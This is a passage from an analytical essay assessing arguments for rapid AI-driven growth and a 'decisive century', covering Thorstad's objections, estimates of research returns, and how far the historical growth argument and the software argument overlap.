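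The software argument is less vulnerable to Thorstad's objections. He notes that Davidson's and Roodman's growth models already include diminishing returns, so the question is whether returns are high enough, which estimates of r try to measure. His example of the algorithm is a special case of Tadepalli's model, in which the limit keeps rising if the share of work left to people keeps shrinking. A feedback loop that needs no new chips can continue after chip progress ends, though with a fixed amount of computing for experiments.

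Thorstad's point about linear gains has held up well. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, each tripling of training compute adds about the same number of points. But linear gains can still feed an accelerating loop if each point makes AI much more useful for research. That increase in usefulness can be measured, and Cunningham and colleagues estimated that it is not yet large enough, which is closer to Thorstad's position than to his opponents'.

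The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Davidson reply to critics of this kind in *Rebooting the singularity*. They distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety, has better arguments for it and is less vulnerable to the objections. They also defend the strong version with data on machine learning and a mathematical model.

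In an online discussion of the draft, a reader objected to the assumption that doubling effective compute doubles the research. Language models need exponentially more compute for steady gains in accuracy, and a company staffed by copies of one researcher would share all of that researcher's blind spots. Kirk-Giannini answered that copies would work on many tasks in parallel instead of perfecting one answer. He imagined duplicating Ava, a talented engineer at a leading AI company. A company that hires more people has to take weaker candidates, but every copy of Ava would be as good as the first. The reader accepted this for a few copies but expected diminishing returns after that, and nobody has data on how thousands of copies would perform.

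The data in the reply also have a weakness. Kirk-Giannini said he had meant to use the simplest estimates of r from Erdil and colleagues because they depend less on the choice of model. But for the chess program Stockfish, the simple method gave a far higher r than the fuller one, so it is a poor basis for concluding that r is above one.

Retreating to a weaker version of the argument is reasonable, since several years of AI progress in one year would be alarming even if progress then slowed down. But Thorstad points out three problems for arguments that assume slower progress. If powerful AI emerges gradually, rivals have time to compete, so it is harder to show that one system or group would end up in control. If the AI is less powerful, its ability to destroy humanity needs a separate argument, and he notes that even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably fall far short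 of that. If the danger is further off, later generations may be better placed to deal with it. The first two problems also make it harder to argue that this century's outcome will last, so the version that best survives Thorstad's criticism is harder to use as a case for a decisive century.

METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled is much better evidence than the story about Turing, but it is a single data point, and Thorstad asked for evidence about many rounds of improvement.

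### Were there ever two arguments?

The growth record and the software argument draw on different data, but both use it to support the same kind of model, a feedback loop between ideas and the researchers who produce them. This limits how well either can support the decisive-century claim when the other is in trouble. Davidson's report says that even his argument from machines replacing workers, which uses no ancient data, reflects the same insight as the argument from history, that growth accelerates when there are increasing returns to the inputs that output can buy. If a huge research workforce turned out to be far less productive than the equations imply, as Trammell suspects it might, the historical and software arguments would both lose much of their force.

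The overlap affects how much the growth record added to the case. Suppose, with invented figures, that the evidence about AI multiplies the odds of a decisive century by 40 and the growth record multiplies them by 5. If the two are independent, together they multiply the odds by 200, which raises a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 to about 17 percent. The evidence about AI alone raises it to only about 4 percent. But suppose the growth record helps mostly by making the shared model believable, which the evidence about AI has already done. The record might then multiply the odds by only 1.5, and the probability with both would be less than 6 percent. In that case, dropping the record would lower the probability only slightly, but the two together would never have reached 15 percent.

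The second case seems closer to the truth. Even the models fitted to history required AI that could replace human workers, so the growth record never supported a case for a decisive century that didn't depend on automation. Within that record, the rise in growth around the industrial revolution depends least on the shared model, since it happened whatever its cause.
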